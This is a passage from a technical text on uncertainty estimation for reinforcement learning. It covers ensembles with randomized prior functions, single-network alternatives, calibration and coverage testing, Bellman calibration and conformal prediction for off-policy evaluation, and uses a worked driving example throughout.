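The network $f_k$ is trainable, and the randomized prior function $p_k$ has fixed random weights. The coefficient β scales $p_k$ and is unrelated to the exploration coefficient β used earlier. Training adjusts $f_k$ until the sum fits the data, so where data are plentiful, $f_k$ cancels $p_k$ and the members agree. Elsewhere, training does not make $f_k$ cancel $p_k$, so the members differ as much as their prior functions do.

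In the reinforcement learning version, each transition has a 50% chance of entering a given member's training data $\mathcal D_k$, and the member minimises

$$\sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in\mathcal D_k}\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}\,(f_k^-+\beta p_k)(s',a')-(f_k+\beta p_k)(s,a)\Big)^2$$

where $f_k^-$ is the target network. The prior function appears on both sides, so doubt about an untried action also affects the states that lead to it. Suppose a recorded action earns nothing and leads to a state with two untried actions. If the members' values for those actions vary independently with a standard deviation of 5, each member values the recorded action at 0.9 times the larger of its two random numbers. The average over many members is about 2.5, although no reward has ever appeared in the data.

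Diverse estimates help exploration because some ensemble member always assigns a high value to an unvisited state. They are a drawback for a cautious controller because, where data are missing, the maximum in the target raises the ensemble's average as well as its spread. Subtracting the spread then partly cancels optimism that the prior functions introduced.

### The exact case

For linear regression with normally distributed noise, this method gives exact draws from the Bayesian posterior. Let the prior distribution of the weights have mean $\bar\theta$ and variance λ, and let the labels have noise variance σ². Draw prior weights $\tilde\theta$ from that distribution, add fresh noise of variance σ² to each label to get $\tilde y_i$, and compute

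$$\theta = \tilde\theta+\arg\min_{\theta'}\left[\sum_i\big(\tilde y_i - x_i^\top(\tilde\theta+\theta')\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\|\theta'\|^2\right]$$

Suppose the value of a trip is $w_1$ on a dry road and $w_1+w_2$ on ice. Let both weights have prior mean 0 and variance 25, let the noise variance be 1, and let the log contain the 100 dry trips with zero reward. One member might draw the prior weights 3 and −4. Its trainable part then learns a first weight of about −3, so that the prior and learned weights sum to about 0, matching the rewards on dry trips. Its second weight stays at 0 because the log has no icy trips and the penalty keeps the weight from moving. The member values a dry trip at about 0 and an icy one at about −4. Over many members, the standard deviation of the estimates is about 0.1 for dry roads and 5 for ice, which matches the posterior from Bayes' rule.

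Randomized least-squares value iteration, described in the previous section, instead pulls the weights towards a random draw. The two forms are equivalent for linear functions but not for neural networks. In tests by Osband and colleagues, pulling a network's weights towards their random starting values gave little or no benefit, while adding a fixed network helped greatly. They suggest that a network has so many weights that restraining them barely limits its output. The starting weights also have to suit the training procedure, so there is less freedom to choose them to express a prior belief.

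No comparable result is known for deep networks trained on temporal-difference targets, where the labels depend on the network's own estimates. Osband and colleagues present the linear result as a sanity check and do not claim correctness beyond it.

### How much the prior functions help

Their main test resembles the diver's grid from the previous section. An agent descends through $N$ rows, with a penalty of 0.01/$N$ for each step to the right and a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. The only policy with a positive return goes right every time. With 20 ensemble members and up to 500,000 episodes, ordinary bootstrapped DQN did better than random exploration but failed on large grids. The version with prior functions kept working as the grids grew to 60 rows, and its learning time rose roughly as $N^3$, compared with $2^N$ for random actions. In a second task, an agent had to swing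 up a pole and balance it, with a small penalty for every movement. Only the ensemble with prior functions earned a positive total reward.

The scale β matters in both tasks. In the pole task, the agent soon settled on standing still when β was small, and learned more slowly when β was large because $f_k$ had to cancel a larger prior term. These experiments show that prior functions stop the members from agreeing too early but, like other exploration results, they are weak evidence that the spread is the right size.

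Random functions can also resemble each other by chance, particularly in a small ensemble. Weng and Li (2023), in *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, plotted ten randomly initialised members over a one-dimensional state. Most were nearly straight lines that passed through zero at the same point, so they agreed there before seeing any data. Weng and Li therefore train the prior functions before learning starts and then keep them fixed. The training rewards each member for preferring different actions from the ensemble's median and for having a strongly curved output, and penalises very large values.

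On a chain where one wrong action ends the episode, Weng and Li's ensemble solved lengths up to 17 within 5,000 episodes. Random prior functions did about as well as no prior functions, which seems to contradict the earlier result. But this test is weak evidence about random prior functions in normal use, because Weng and Li picked a new ensemble member at every step instead of keeping one for the whole episode, which removes most of the benefit of deep exploration. Training prior functions to disagree also has a drawback for anyone who wants calibrated uncertainty, because the functions no longer represent a sample of plausible beliefs and their spread depends on the settings of the training objective.

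### Using the whole ensemble at each step

Bootstrapped DQN follows one ensemble member per episode. Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017), in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, instead apply the upper-confidence-bound score from the first section at every step. They add an uncertainty bonus of 0.1 times the standard deviation of the members' Q-values to the mean of those values. With ten members and 40 million frames per game, this rule had the highest game score in 30 of 49 Atari games when compared with double DQN, bootstrapped DQN and a majority vote of the members.

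The ensemble had no prior functions and no resampling, so the bonus vanishes wherever the heads give the same estimate for lack of data. Among the five games with sparse rewards, the bonus did best in two, which is no more than the majority vote did. Five games are too few to prove that the missing diversity was the cause, but the result is what we would expect from the zero-reward example.

### Draws that are consistent across states

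Another line of work calculates a variance for each Q-value directly, by passing uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones. *Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron and colleagues, 2018) proves that this is neither sufficient nor necessary for exploration by posterior sampling. Suppose an agent draws every Q-value independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same value for all the actions in a state. The chance that it carries out any particular sequence of $L$ actions is then at most $2^{-L}$, or about one in a million for 20 actions, however large the variances are. Exploration depends on the correlation between draws, because an agent that draws a high value for a distant state must also draw high values for the actions that lead there if it is to reach that state.

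Their own method gets this correlation from a single random draw. It represents each state and action by features $\phi(s,a)$ and assumes that the average reward is $\phi(s,a)^\top w$. The successor features are the discounted sum of all the features the policy will encounter:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

Bayesian linear regression on the recorded rewards gives a distribution for $w$ with covariance Σ. Each draw of $w$ determines all the Q-values, and each Q-value has variance $\psi^\top\Sigma\,\psi$. At the crossing, the successor feature for hard braking after holding speed is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The average outcome of hard braking has a standard error of 9.5, so it contributes 0.09 × 9.5 = 0.85 to the uncertainty about holding speed, as before.

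On a tree-shaped exploration task, bootstrapped DQN needed about 25 times as much computation as the method of Janz and colleagues for similar performance. On 49 Atari games, they report a median score of 2.09 times the human level, compared with 1.60 for bootstrapped DQN without prior functions, although both methods did badly in Montezuma's Revenge. Their method saves computation by treating the transition probabilities as known. At the crossing, it would include uncertainty about what braking leads to but not about how often a pedestrian steps out. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore underestimate the uncertainty.

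Their criticism applies to agents that act on random draws. A cautious controller that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation uses only the mean and variance of each Q-value, so correct variances are enough for that purpose.

### One network in place of many

Training ten or twenty networks is expensive, and several methods try to get the same information from one.

**Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training and uses the spread over repeated predictions as the uncertainty. It needs only one ordinary network, but its spread does not shrink as data accumulate. Osband and colleagues prove that copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged. For a simple linear network with $d$ units, each kept with probability $p$, the standard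 deviation is

$$\sigma=\mu\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{dp}}$$

where μ is the mean prediction. With 100 units and $p=0.5$, it is always 10% of the estimate. For holding speed past the van it would be 0.72, which looks reasonable beside the correct 0.85, but it would still be 0.72 after ten million braking events. Slowing down would get 0.71, although the log leaves almost no doubt about its value. An estimate of zero would get no uncertainty at all.

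Temporal-difference training adds another fault. Let $X$ be a random prediction with mean μ and variance σ², and let $Y$ be an independent random target with mean $\mu_Y$ and variance $\sigma_Y^2$. Their expected squared difference is

$$\mathbb E\left[(X-Y)^2\right]=(\mu-\mu_Y)^2+\sigma^2+\sigma_Y^2$$

Setting the prediction's σ to zero minimises this, however uncertain the target is. An ensemble avoids the problem because each member has its own target.

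An epistemic neural network takes a random vector as an extra input, and each vector gives a different plausible prediction. An **epinet** is a small network that adds this ability to a large one. It receives the random vector and the large network's internal features, and part of it is a fixed prior function. Many draws of the vector then replace the many members of an ensemble. However, all the draws depend on the same features. If the large network represents icy and dry roads identically, the draws cannot give different predictions about the effect of ice unless the epinet also receives the original input.

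**Universal value-function uncertainties (UVU).** Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, test whether a network can reconstruct a value function that is already known. They start with a fixed random network $g$ and invent rewards for which $g$ is the correct Q-function:

$$r_g=g(s,a)-\gamma\,g(s',a')$$

A second network $u$ then learns from these rewards by temporal-difference training on the recorded transitions. The uncertainty is $(u-g)^2$.

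For example, suppose $g$ is 3 in one state and 5 in the next, and γ is 0.9. The invented reward for moving between them is 3 − 0.9 × 5 = −1.5. If the log includes what follows the second state, $u$ learns the value 5 there and −1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 3 in the first state, so both errors are zero. If the policy's next action is missing from the log, $u$ might stay at its starting value of 1 in the second state. It then learns −1.5 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.6 in the first state, an error of 3.6. With random network distillation, an older method that trains $u$ to copy $g$ directly, the error in the first state would be zero because that state is in the log.

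The difference mattered in a test where an agent had to open a door of a given colour. The recorded policy was expert but consistently failed at some doors, such as those on the north wall. The trained agents could reject the tasks they were most uncertain about, and the table shows their average return on the rest. The ensembles are bootstrapped DQNs with prior functions.

| Method | Grid size 5 | Grid size 8 | Grid size 10 |
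|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random rejection | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

UVU, using a single network with several outputs, matched the largest ensemble. Choosing which tasks to reject by random network distillation did worse than rejecting them at random, because the first state was familiar even when the data needed later were missing.

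**Contextual similarity distillation (CSD).** For very wide networks, theory gives a formula for the variance of an infinitely large ensemble. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, train one network to approximate it:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]=\Theta(x,x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x)$$

$X$ is the training data, and Θ measures how similar two inputs are to the network. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is how much the data reduce it. If there is one training point and every input has a similarity of 1 to itself, a new input with a similarity of 0.8 to the training point has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With a similarity of 0.1, the variance is 0.99. Inverting the matrix is impractical for large datasets, but the second term is also the solution to a regression problem whose labels are similarities,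 so a network can learn it.

The researchers tested whether the method gives unfamiliar images higher uncertainty than familiar ones. It correctly ranked a random pair, one familiar and one unfamiliar, 96.6% of the time, compared with 94.0% for an ensemble of 15, 92.3% for an ensemble of 3 and 85.7% for Monte Carlo dropout. This score depends only on the ranking, so doubling every uncertainty would not change it. The method measures only how unfamiliar the current input is, so a learner would need a further step to carry that uncertainty back from later states, as UVU does.

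UVU and CSD imitate ensembles whose members train on the same data and differ only in their starting weights, and neither variance formula contains the recorded rewards. Both methods would therefore give hard braking the same uncertainty whether none or five of the ten recorded events ended in a collision. Once $u$ has learned those ten events, its error would be close to zero. The methods detect gaps in the log, but the 0.85 points of uncertainty at the crossing come from noisy outcomes in events the log does contain. A controller would have to estimate that uncertainty by resampling.

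**Rank-one networks.** Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep separate members but let them share most of their weights. Each layer has one common weight matrix $W$, and member $k$ adds two vectors:

$$W_k=W\circ(v_k s_k^\top)$$

The circle means multiplication entry by entry. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten members need about 71,000 weights instead of 655,000. On recorded data from three simulated robots, where 100 is an expert's score, the method averaged 83.6, compared with 74.4 for PBRL, which uses separate networks with prior functions. Training took 17.8 seconds per epoch, compared with 103 for PBRL. The two methods also differ in their training objectives and in how often they update the policy, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain in score or speed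 comes from sharing weights. The members are not independent, because each can vary the common matrix only by rescaling its rows and columns.

### Choosing the number of members, the layers to share and the prior scale

The spread of a small ensemble is an unreliable estimate of the true spread. Zanger and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks, the variance estimate from $K$ members follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. So the chance that the reported standard deviation is less than half the true one is 22% with three members and about 1% with ten. In the door task, going from 3 to 15 members on the largest grid raised the return by 1.45, and going from 15 to 35 raised it by another 0.44. Osband and colleagues also found that the benefit of more members levelled off early. Ten looks like a sensible minimum where safety depends on the spread, but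 extra members only reduce sampling noise and do not correct a fault that every member shares.

The number also has a side effect in methods that use the lowest Q-value in the ensemble as the target, because the minimum falls as members are added. For normally distributed values it lies on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean with two members, 1.54 with ten and 1.87 with twenty. On one walking task, Nguyen and colleagues obtained a score of 113 with ten members but almost zero with either two or twenty. With two, the Q-values grew to about 3 × 10¹¹, and with twenty they fell to about −2 × 10¹². (Whether members should share targets at all in offline learning is a question for a later section.)

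Separate networks are safer when there is enough compute to train them, because if members share their early layers, any failure of those layers to detect an unusual input affects every member. For games with image input, sharing those layers may be the only practical option. Osband and colleagues shared them in Montezuma's Revenge, and the prior functions still made a large difference. Prior functions need no training, so giving each head its own adds fairly little computation.

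The prior scale β is the hardest choice, because it determines the stated uncertainty where no data can correct it. Suppose the car meets a road surface that is missing from the log, the members' average value for holding speed is 8, and the controller subtracts one standard deviation. If β gives a spread of 0.5, the score is 7.5 and the car holds its speed, since slowing down is worth 7.1. If β gives a spread of 2, the score is 6 and the car slows down. The log has no data to support either spread. The range of possible outcomes helps somewhat. A single pass can end anywhere between −90 and 9, so a spread of 0.5 on an unknown surface is hard to defend. A better way to choose β is to withhold all trips under one logged condition, such as rain, train on the rest, and compare the spread on the withheld trips with the actual errors.

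## Testing whether the uncertainty is calibrated, and correcting it

Researchers use "calibration" for at least three different tests that compare an ensemble's spread with its errors. An ensemble can score perfectly on two of them and still give intervals that never contain the true value.

### Coverage, correlation and detection

An interval coverage test counts how often a 90% interval contains the true value. A correlation test checks whether estimates with a larger stated uncertainty also have larger errors. A detection test checks whether inputs unlike the training data get a higher uncertainty than familiar ones. The usual detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

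Suppose an ensemble gives these invented estimates of the value of holding speed past the parked van, and new logs would give similar results.

| Condition | In the log? | Estimate | True value | Error | Stated standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | yes | 7.4 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 7.3 to 7.5 |
| Dry, dusk | yes | 7.3 | 6.9 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 7.1 to 7.5 |
| Rain | yes | 7.0 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 6.8 to 7.2 |
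| Snow | no | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 6.7 to 8.3 |
| Fog | no | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 6.8 to 9.2 |
| Ice | no | 7.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 6.2 to 9.4 |

The stated standard deviation is a quarter of the error in every row, so the correlation between them is 1. Every unfamiliar condition has a higher uncertainty than every familiar one, so the AUROC is also 1. But none of the six intervals contains the true value. Multiplying every standard deviation by 2.5 would make all six intervals contain it. The correlation and AUROC would stay the same because they don't depend on the scale of the uncertainty.

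A cautious controller depends on that scale. In fog, subtracting one standard deviation from the estimated value of holding speed leaves 7.25, which is still above the 7.1 for slowing down, so the car holds its speed.

A useless method can also have good coverage. An interval from −90 to 9 contains the true value in every condition, but it is the same for a dry road and for ice.

A low correlation, however, does not necessarily mean the ensemble is poorly calibrated. Suppose half the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the other half have a standard deviation of 2, and the ensemble predicts both standard deviations correctly. The correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the size of the error is then only 0.39, because many of the more uncertain estimates happen to have small errors. If every estimate were equally uncertain, even a perfectly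 calibrated ensemble would show no correlation.

### Running a coverage test

In a simulator, a coverage test takes four steps:

1. Compute the target policy's true value, either exactly or by running the policy many times.
2. Generate a dataset of the same size as the real log, using a similar behaviour policy.
3. Run the whole estimation procedure, including any tuning, and record the interval.
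4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new, independent datasets. Report the share of intervals that contain the true value, their average width, and how many miss on each side.

The estimate of the true value must be much more precise than the intervals it is used to test. The return from a single fast pass at the crossing has a standard deviation of about 10, so the average of 10,000 simulated passes has a standard error of about 0.1. That is precise enough to test an interval based on a standard error of 0.85. With only 16 passes, the standard error would be 2.5, which is too large.

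The measured coverage has its own sampling error. If the true coverage is $c$ and there are $D$ datasets, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{D}}$$

With 200 datasets, the number Kostrikov and Nachum used, the measured coverage of a 90% interval has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a correct method will usually score between 86% and 94%. The standard error is 4 points with 50 datasets and 13 with five, and reducing it to 1 point takes 900 datasets. Testing on 200 datasets with 100 resamples each requires 20,000 regressions. At ten minutes per regression, that is 139 days on one machine, which may be why tests with neural networks often have only a handful of runs.

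Testing 1,000 states from one log takes less work but cannot replace testing on independent datasets. If that log happens to contain no collisions, the estimated values of all the states near parked vans will be too high.

The direction of the misses matters for safety. The lower end of a symmetric 90% interval should be a 95% lower bound. If all the misses come from overestimates, the true value falls below that bound 10% of the time, not 5%, even though the interval's overall coverage is correct.

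Average coverage can also hide failures where data are scarce. Suppose three quarters of the test cases have good data support and their intervals always contain the true value, while the intervals for the rest contain it only 60% of the time. Overall coverage is then 90%. Evaluators should therefore break down the results by data support, choosing the groups before anyone looks at the errors. For single actions, they can group states by how often the logged policy visits them. For whole policies, they can vary how far the behaviour policy is from the target and report each setting separately.

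A good calibration result from a simulator applies only to tasks similar to the simulated one. In the tests described earlier, resampled fitted Q-evaluation came close to the intended coverage with more than about 50 episodes, but this would not hold for a task whose important events are rarer.

### Why a plain Q-ensemble is not a confidence interval

Kostrikov and Nachum mention in passing, without figures, that plain ensembling gave poor confidence intervals in their initial off-policy evaluation experiments. There is good reason to expect this, because the spread among members trained on the same data reflects their starting weights and training rather than how the estimate would change with another dataset (see the section on bootstrapped DQN).

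A plain ensemble also lacks the bootstrap's correction for bias. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one fixed policy, but in bootstrapped DQN each member learns the value of its own preferred actions. The spread among members therefore reflects differences between their policies as well as uncertainty about values.

Resampling would fix only part of the problem, because ensemble members can share errors that don't appear in their spread. Suppose the spread σ correctly measures how much the estimate varies between datasets, but every member has the same bias. A 90% interval then contains the true value only 74% of the time if the bias equals σ, and 36% of the time if the bias is twice σ.

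Stopping training early produces a bias of this kind. One simulation in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) stopped fitted Q-evaluation after four rounds in a task with 120 steps and a discount factor of 0.985. If every step earned the same reward, four rounds starting from an estimate of zero would capture only 7% of the value. Ten networks trained this way would agree closely on an estimate that was far too low. A function class that cannot represent the true values has a similar effect.

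Maximisation also biases every ensemble member's estimates upward. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each member's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the members' highest estimates will average 1.54, with a standard deviation of only 0.59. A 90% interval based on that mean and standard deviation would run from about 0.6 to 2.5 and exclude the true value. Double DQN reduces this bias, and fitted Q-evaluation avoids it because it takes no maximum.

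The previous section described two more sources of shared error. Several members can have features in common, and states can be missing from the log. In those missing states, the prior scale, rather than evidence, determines how much the members disagree.

### What the DEVOTE study measured

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, examined how neural networks represent uncertainty, how temporal-difference training carries that uncertainty to earlier states, and how a policy that seeks out uncertainty keeps up as the uncertainty changes. Their exploration algorithm, DEVOTE, combines their remedies for problems in these areas.

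The experiments tested representation on ordinary regression, without reinforcement learning. In eight standard datasets, the points were sorted by one input and the middle third was withheld as unfamiliar data. A further synthetic task had training points in three clusters. The experiments compared a bootstrapped ensemble of ten networks with epistemic neural networks, the class that includes epinets. These epistemic networks had only ten possible random inputs, so in practice they worked like ten-member ensembles with prior functions.

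One version had ordinary random networks as priors. The other used sums of cosine waves with random frequencies, called random Fourier priors. Their length scale ℓ controls how quickly the function changes. The correlation between its values at two points a distance $d$ apart is about

$$e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$$

With ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and only 0.01 at a distance of 3. The Fourier priors kept the uncertainty in the gaps between clusters. The ordinary random networks lost it because they were nearly straight lines, and training that cancels a straight line at two clusters also cancels it everywhere between them.

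| Method | Detection, real data | Correlation, real data | Detection, synthetic | Correlation, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.931 | 0.410 |
| Ordinary network priors | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.995 | 0.393 |
| Fourier priors, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.997 | 0.596 |
| Fourier priors, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.997 | 0.681 |

On the real data, the Fourier priors were best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the bootstrapped ensemble's uncertainty followed the size of the errors more closely. One likely reason is that the prior-based methods learned their uncertainty without the labels, so they had no information about which outcomes were noisy. The correlations for real data are approximate because the true values were unknown, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues had to use the predictions of a network trained on the full dataset instead.

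With temporal-difference training, the prior functions cause a new problem. If $g$ is the fixed prior, the trainable network effectively learns from the reward

$$\tilde r = r+\gamma g(s',a')-g(s,a)$$

If $g$ is 3 in one state and 5 in the next, and γ is 0.9, a step that earned nothing looks like a reward of 1.5. This noise spreads to earlier states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore used three networks. The first learns the average value from the real rewards, the second learns to cancel the prior on visited states, and the third propagates any uncancelled remainder to earlier states.

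To test this, they froze a partly trained policy on two simulated tasks, a pole on a cart and a running robot, and estimated the values of 120 chosen states in each. They compared the third of the states that the policy was most likely to visit with the third it was least likely to visit. Separating the networks improved both detection and correlation at every length scale on the pole task, but only when ℓ was at least 2.5 on the running robot. Ordinary training gave nearly the same uncertainty to familiar and unfamiliar states on the pole task, and it overestimated values on both tasks.

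Neither method predicted well in some of the rarely visited regions. Diaz-Bone and colleagues say that their plotted bands, which are one standard deviation wide, are not calibrated confidence intervals. They did not run a coverage test, so the results show that the uncertainty was higher in more suitable places but not that it was the right size.

Exploration was difficult because the network's target keeps changing. As the learner visits new states, their uncertainty falls and the most interesting region moves elsewhere. In a U-shaped maze, learners eventually stopped adapting and never explored the second arm. Periodically moving some weights partway back to random values fixed this. The complete algorithm explored more than the baselines in two of three tasks without rewards, tied for best in the third, and earned the highest return in two robot tasks with rewards.

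One of the helpful changes also makes the uncertainty harder to interpret. DEVOTE adds up the absolute values of the uncancelled prior terms along a path, so a term of +2 followed by one of −2 counts as 4, ignoring discounting, instead of cancelling. The sum is a strong exploration bonus, but it is no longer the spread of a set of plausible value functions. If a cautious controller subtracted it from a value estimate, there would be no reason to expect the result to have any particular coverage.

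### Correcting the value estimates

Bellman calibration addresses biases that every member of an ensemble might share. Van der Laan and Kallus call a value estimate $\hat v$ Bellman calibrated if

$$\hat v(S)=\mathbb E_\pi\left[R+\gamma\hat v(S')\mid \hat v(S)\right]$$

For example, among all states with an estimated value of 8, the reward plus the discounted estimate of the next state's value should average 8. This is calibration of a point estimate, and the method does not produce an interval.

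Suppose a model gives every state a value of either 10 or 4, and γ is 0.9. The states valued at 10 give an average reward of 2, and half of their next states are valued at 10 and half at 4. Their average target is 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3, so 10 is too high. The states valued at 4 give an average reward of 0.3 and always lead to states valued at 4, so their average target is 0.3 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.9. Replacing 10 and 4 with 8.3 and 3.9 changes the targets again, and repeating the calculation converges to about 6.1 and 3.

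The general method sorts states into bins by their original estimate, computes the average target in each bin, and repeats. It learns only a function of the original estimate, which is a single number, so it doesn't need Bellman completeness or a function class that contains the true value function. In the simulation that stopped after four rounds, it reduced the mean squared error of the values by about 22%. When the rewards had changed since the model was trained, a correction fitted to 100 recent transitions reduced the error by 37%.

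Bellman calibration is a weak condition, however. A model that gives every state the same value, the average reward divided by 1 − γ, satisfies it perfectly. Errors can also cancel within a bin, so a dangerous state and a safe one with the same estimate keep that same estimate. Van der Laan and Kallus prove the bound

$$\|\hat v-v\|\le\frac{\sqrt C}{1-\gamma}\,(\text{calibration error}+\text{refinement error})$$

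where $v$ is the true value function and $C$, which is at least 1, measures how far the policy drifts from the states in the data. The refinement error is what would remain after the best possible adjustment of the original estimates. Calibration cannot reduce it. With γ at 0.99, the bound multiplies both errors by at least 100.

Van der Laan and Kallus corrected neural-network Q-functions for eleven target policies on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The best version improved consistency more than accuracy, lowering the Bellman calibration error by 21% but the error in the policies' estimated values by only about 2%. Two simpler corrections, a straight line and a monotone curve, could make the calibration error worse.

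The method also requires calibration data that is separate from the training data, and the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities must have an upper limit. Either those ratios or a model of the targets must be accurate. For Hopper, van der Laan and Kallus avoided the ratios by calibrating Q-values on the logged states and actions, so the guarantee applies to those logged pairs and not to the states the new policy would visit.

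### Correcting the occupancy weights

A related correction adjusts the occupancy ratio $w(s,a)$, the measure of data support introduced earlier. Estimates of this ratio often rank states correctly but have the wrong scale. In *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, van der Laan and Kallus (2026) replace each estimated ratio with a nondecreasing function of itself. This keeps the ratios in the same order, except that neighbouring ones may become equal, and it can shrink extreme values.

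The condition resembles the one for values but runs forwards in time. How often the policy visits a state depends on how often it starts there and how often it arrives from other states. Among states and actions with the same estimated weight, the average weight implied by those starts and arrivals should equal the estimate.

Van der Laan and Kallus tested the correction on four estimators. On recorded data from simulated robots, the mean error in policy value fell from 2.99 to 0.71. The benefit depended strongly on data support, which they measured by the effective sample size as a share of the data. The error fell by 81% where that share was at least half and by 75% where it was between a tenth and a half, but rose by 17% where it was below a tenth.

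The correction also made the best estimator, the paper's own fitted occupancy-ratio method, less accurate. Its weights became more consistent, but its value error more than doubled, from 0.465 to 1.03. The other three estimators had an average value error of about 0.60 after correction, still worse than the best estimator's uncorrected 0.465. Selecting an estimator by calibration error alone could therefore make the value estimate worse.

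### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction produces an interval around the output of any prediction model. For a model that predicts the return of a trip, an analyst applies the model to 99 trips it was not trained on, sorts the errors by size, and takes the 90th smallest. The interval for a new trip is the prediction plus or minus that error. If the new trip comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its return falls within the interval at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is badly wrong, but the interval will then be wide.

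The argument requires the 100 trips to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Independent trips under the same policy and conditions are exchangeable.

The interval is for a single return, not the policy's average value, and this distinction matters a lot when accidents are rare. At the crossing, an interval from 0 to 14.4, centred on the value of 7.2, contains 99% of the returns from fast passes, and the 1% outside it are the collisions.

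Long tasks add the problem that a log ends before the full return is known. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, fill in the missing part with a model of the distribution of returns. They add up $k$ recorded rewards and then draw the remainder from the model:

$$\tilde G=\sum_{h=0}^{k-1}\gamma^h r_{t+h}+\gamma^k\tilde G(s_{t+k})$$

The errors are the differences between these approximate returns and the estimated values. Consecutive steps of an episode resemble each other, so the method calibrates on random samples of steps from the log. It gives more weight to states that are common at the start of a new episode. It repeats the sampling and calibration many times and keeps the values that fall in enough of the resulting intervals.

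The intervals lose the exact guarantee, because they depend on the model and on estimated weights. Gan and colleagues prove that, in large samples, coverage falls short of the intended level by at most

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|\hat w-w|+\sqrt{2L\gamma^k\,\mathbb E[W]}$$

Here $\hat w$ and $w$ are the estimated and true sampling weights, $W$ is the model's largest error over all states, and $L$ limits how concentrated the returns can be. Using more recorded rewards reduces the second term. The theorem requires returns that vary smoothly, so it does not cover a task like the crossing, where only three returns are possible.

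In two small simulated tasks, the 90% intervals contained close to 90% of the returns, while intervals taken directly from the return model contained too few.

### When the new policy changes the data

Exchangeability fails when the calibration trips come from one policy and the new trips from another. Suppose an analyst wants an 80% interval for the return of "always hold speed" and calibrates it on the crossing log, in which drivers slowed on 99% of passes. Most of the logged returns are 8, because slowing loses 1 point and the crossing is then clear. These returns differ from the estimate of 7.2 by 0.8, so the interval runs from 6.4 to 8.0. Fast passes return 9, 0 or −90, so the "80%" interval contains none of them, and logging more passes would not fix this.

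For single decisions, Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, restore exchangeability by discarding data. They keep each logged decision with probability

$$\frac1B\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}$$

where $B$ is the largest value that the ratio can take. The decisions that remain have the same distribution as decisions made by the target policy. If $B$ is 100, as it is at the crossing, about one decision in 100 survives, so 10,000 passes shrink to 100. If the drivers had never held their speed, $B$ would be infinite and the method could not start. It also needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and errors in estimating them weaken the guarantee.

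Wan and colleagues also address the fact that the usual conformal guarantee is an average over many calibration datasets, while a hospital or a carmaker has only one. With 100 calibration cases, the real coverage of a 90% interval typically varies by about 3 percentage points from one dataset to another. Their method ensures, with a chosen confidence, that the interval from a single dataset has at least the intended coverage. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, it uses the 96th smallest of 100 errors, while ordinary conformal prediction would use the 91st.

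The requirement becomes severe for rare events. For 99% coverage with the same confidence, at least 299 decisions must survive, which would take nearly 30,000 logged passes at the crossing. With fewer, the method returns an infinitely wide interval. That is at least a clear warning, unlike the bootstrap's interval of zero width for a log without accidents. (Researchers also use conformal calibration to set how pessimistic a learner should be, which the next section covers.)

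A sequence of decisions needs a correction for every step. Gan and colleagues multiply the probability ratios over the $k$ recorded steps. With a larger $k$, their method relies less on the return model but more on the weights, which can grow with every step, as in importance sampling. Their experiments used target policies close to the behaviour policy. The largest ratio for a single step was 1.5 in the two-state task and no more than about 1.2 in the others, including the Mountain Car simulation. Their good coverage is therefore little evidence of how the method would perform in a case like the crossing, where the ratio is 100.

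## Learning cautiously from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning uses a log to choose a policy and collects no more data. Estimation errors are more harmful here than when only evaluating a policy, because the learner searches for actions with high estimated values, and many of the highest estimates are too high.

### How a small error grows

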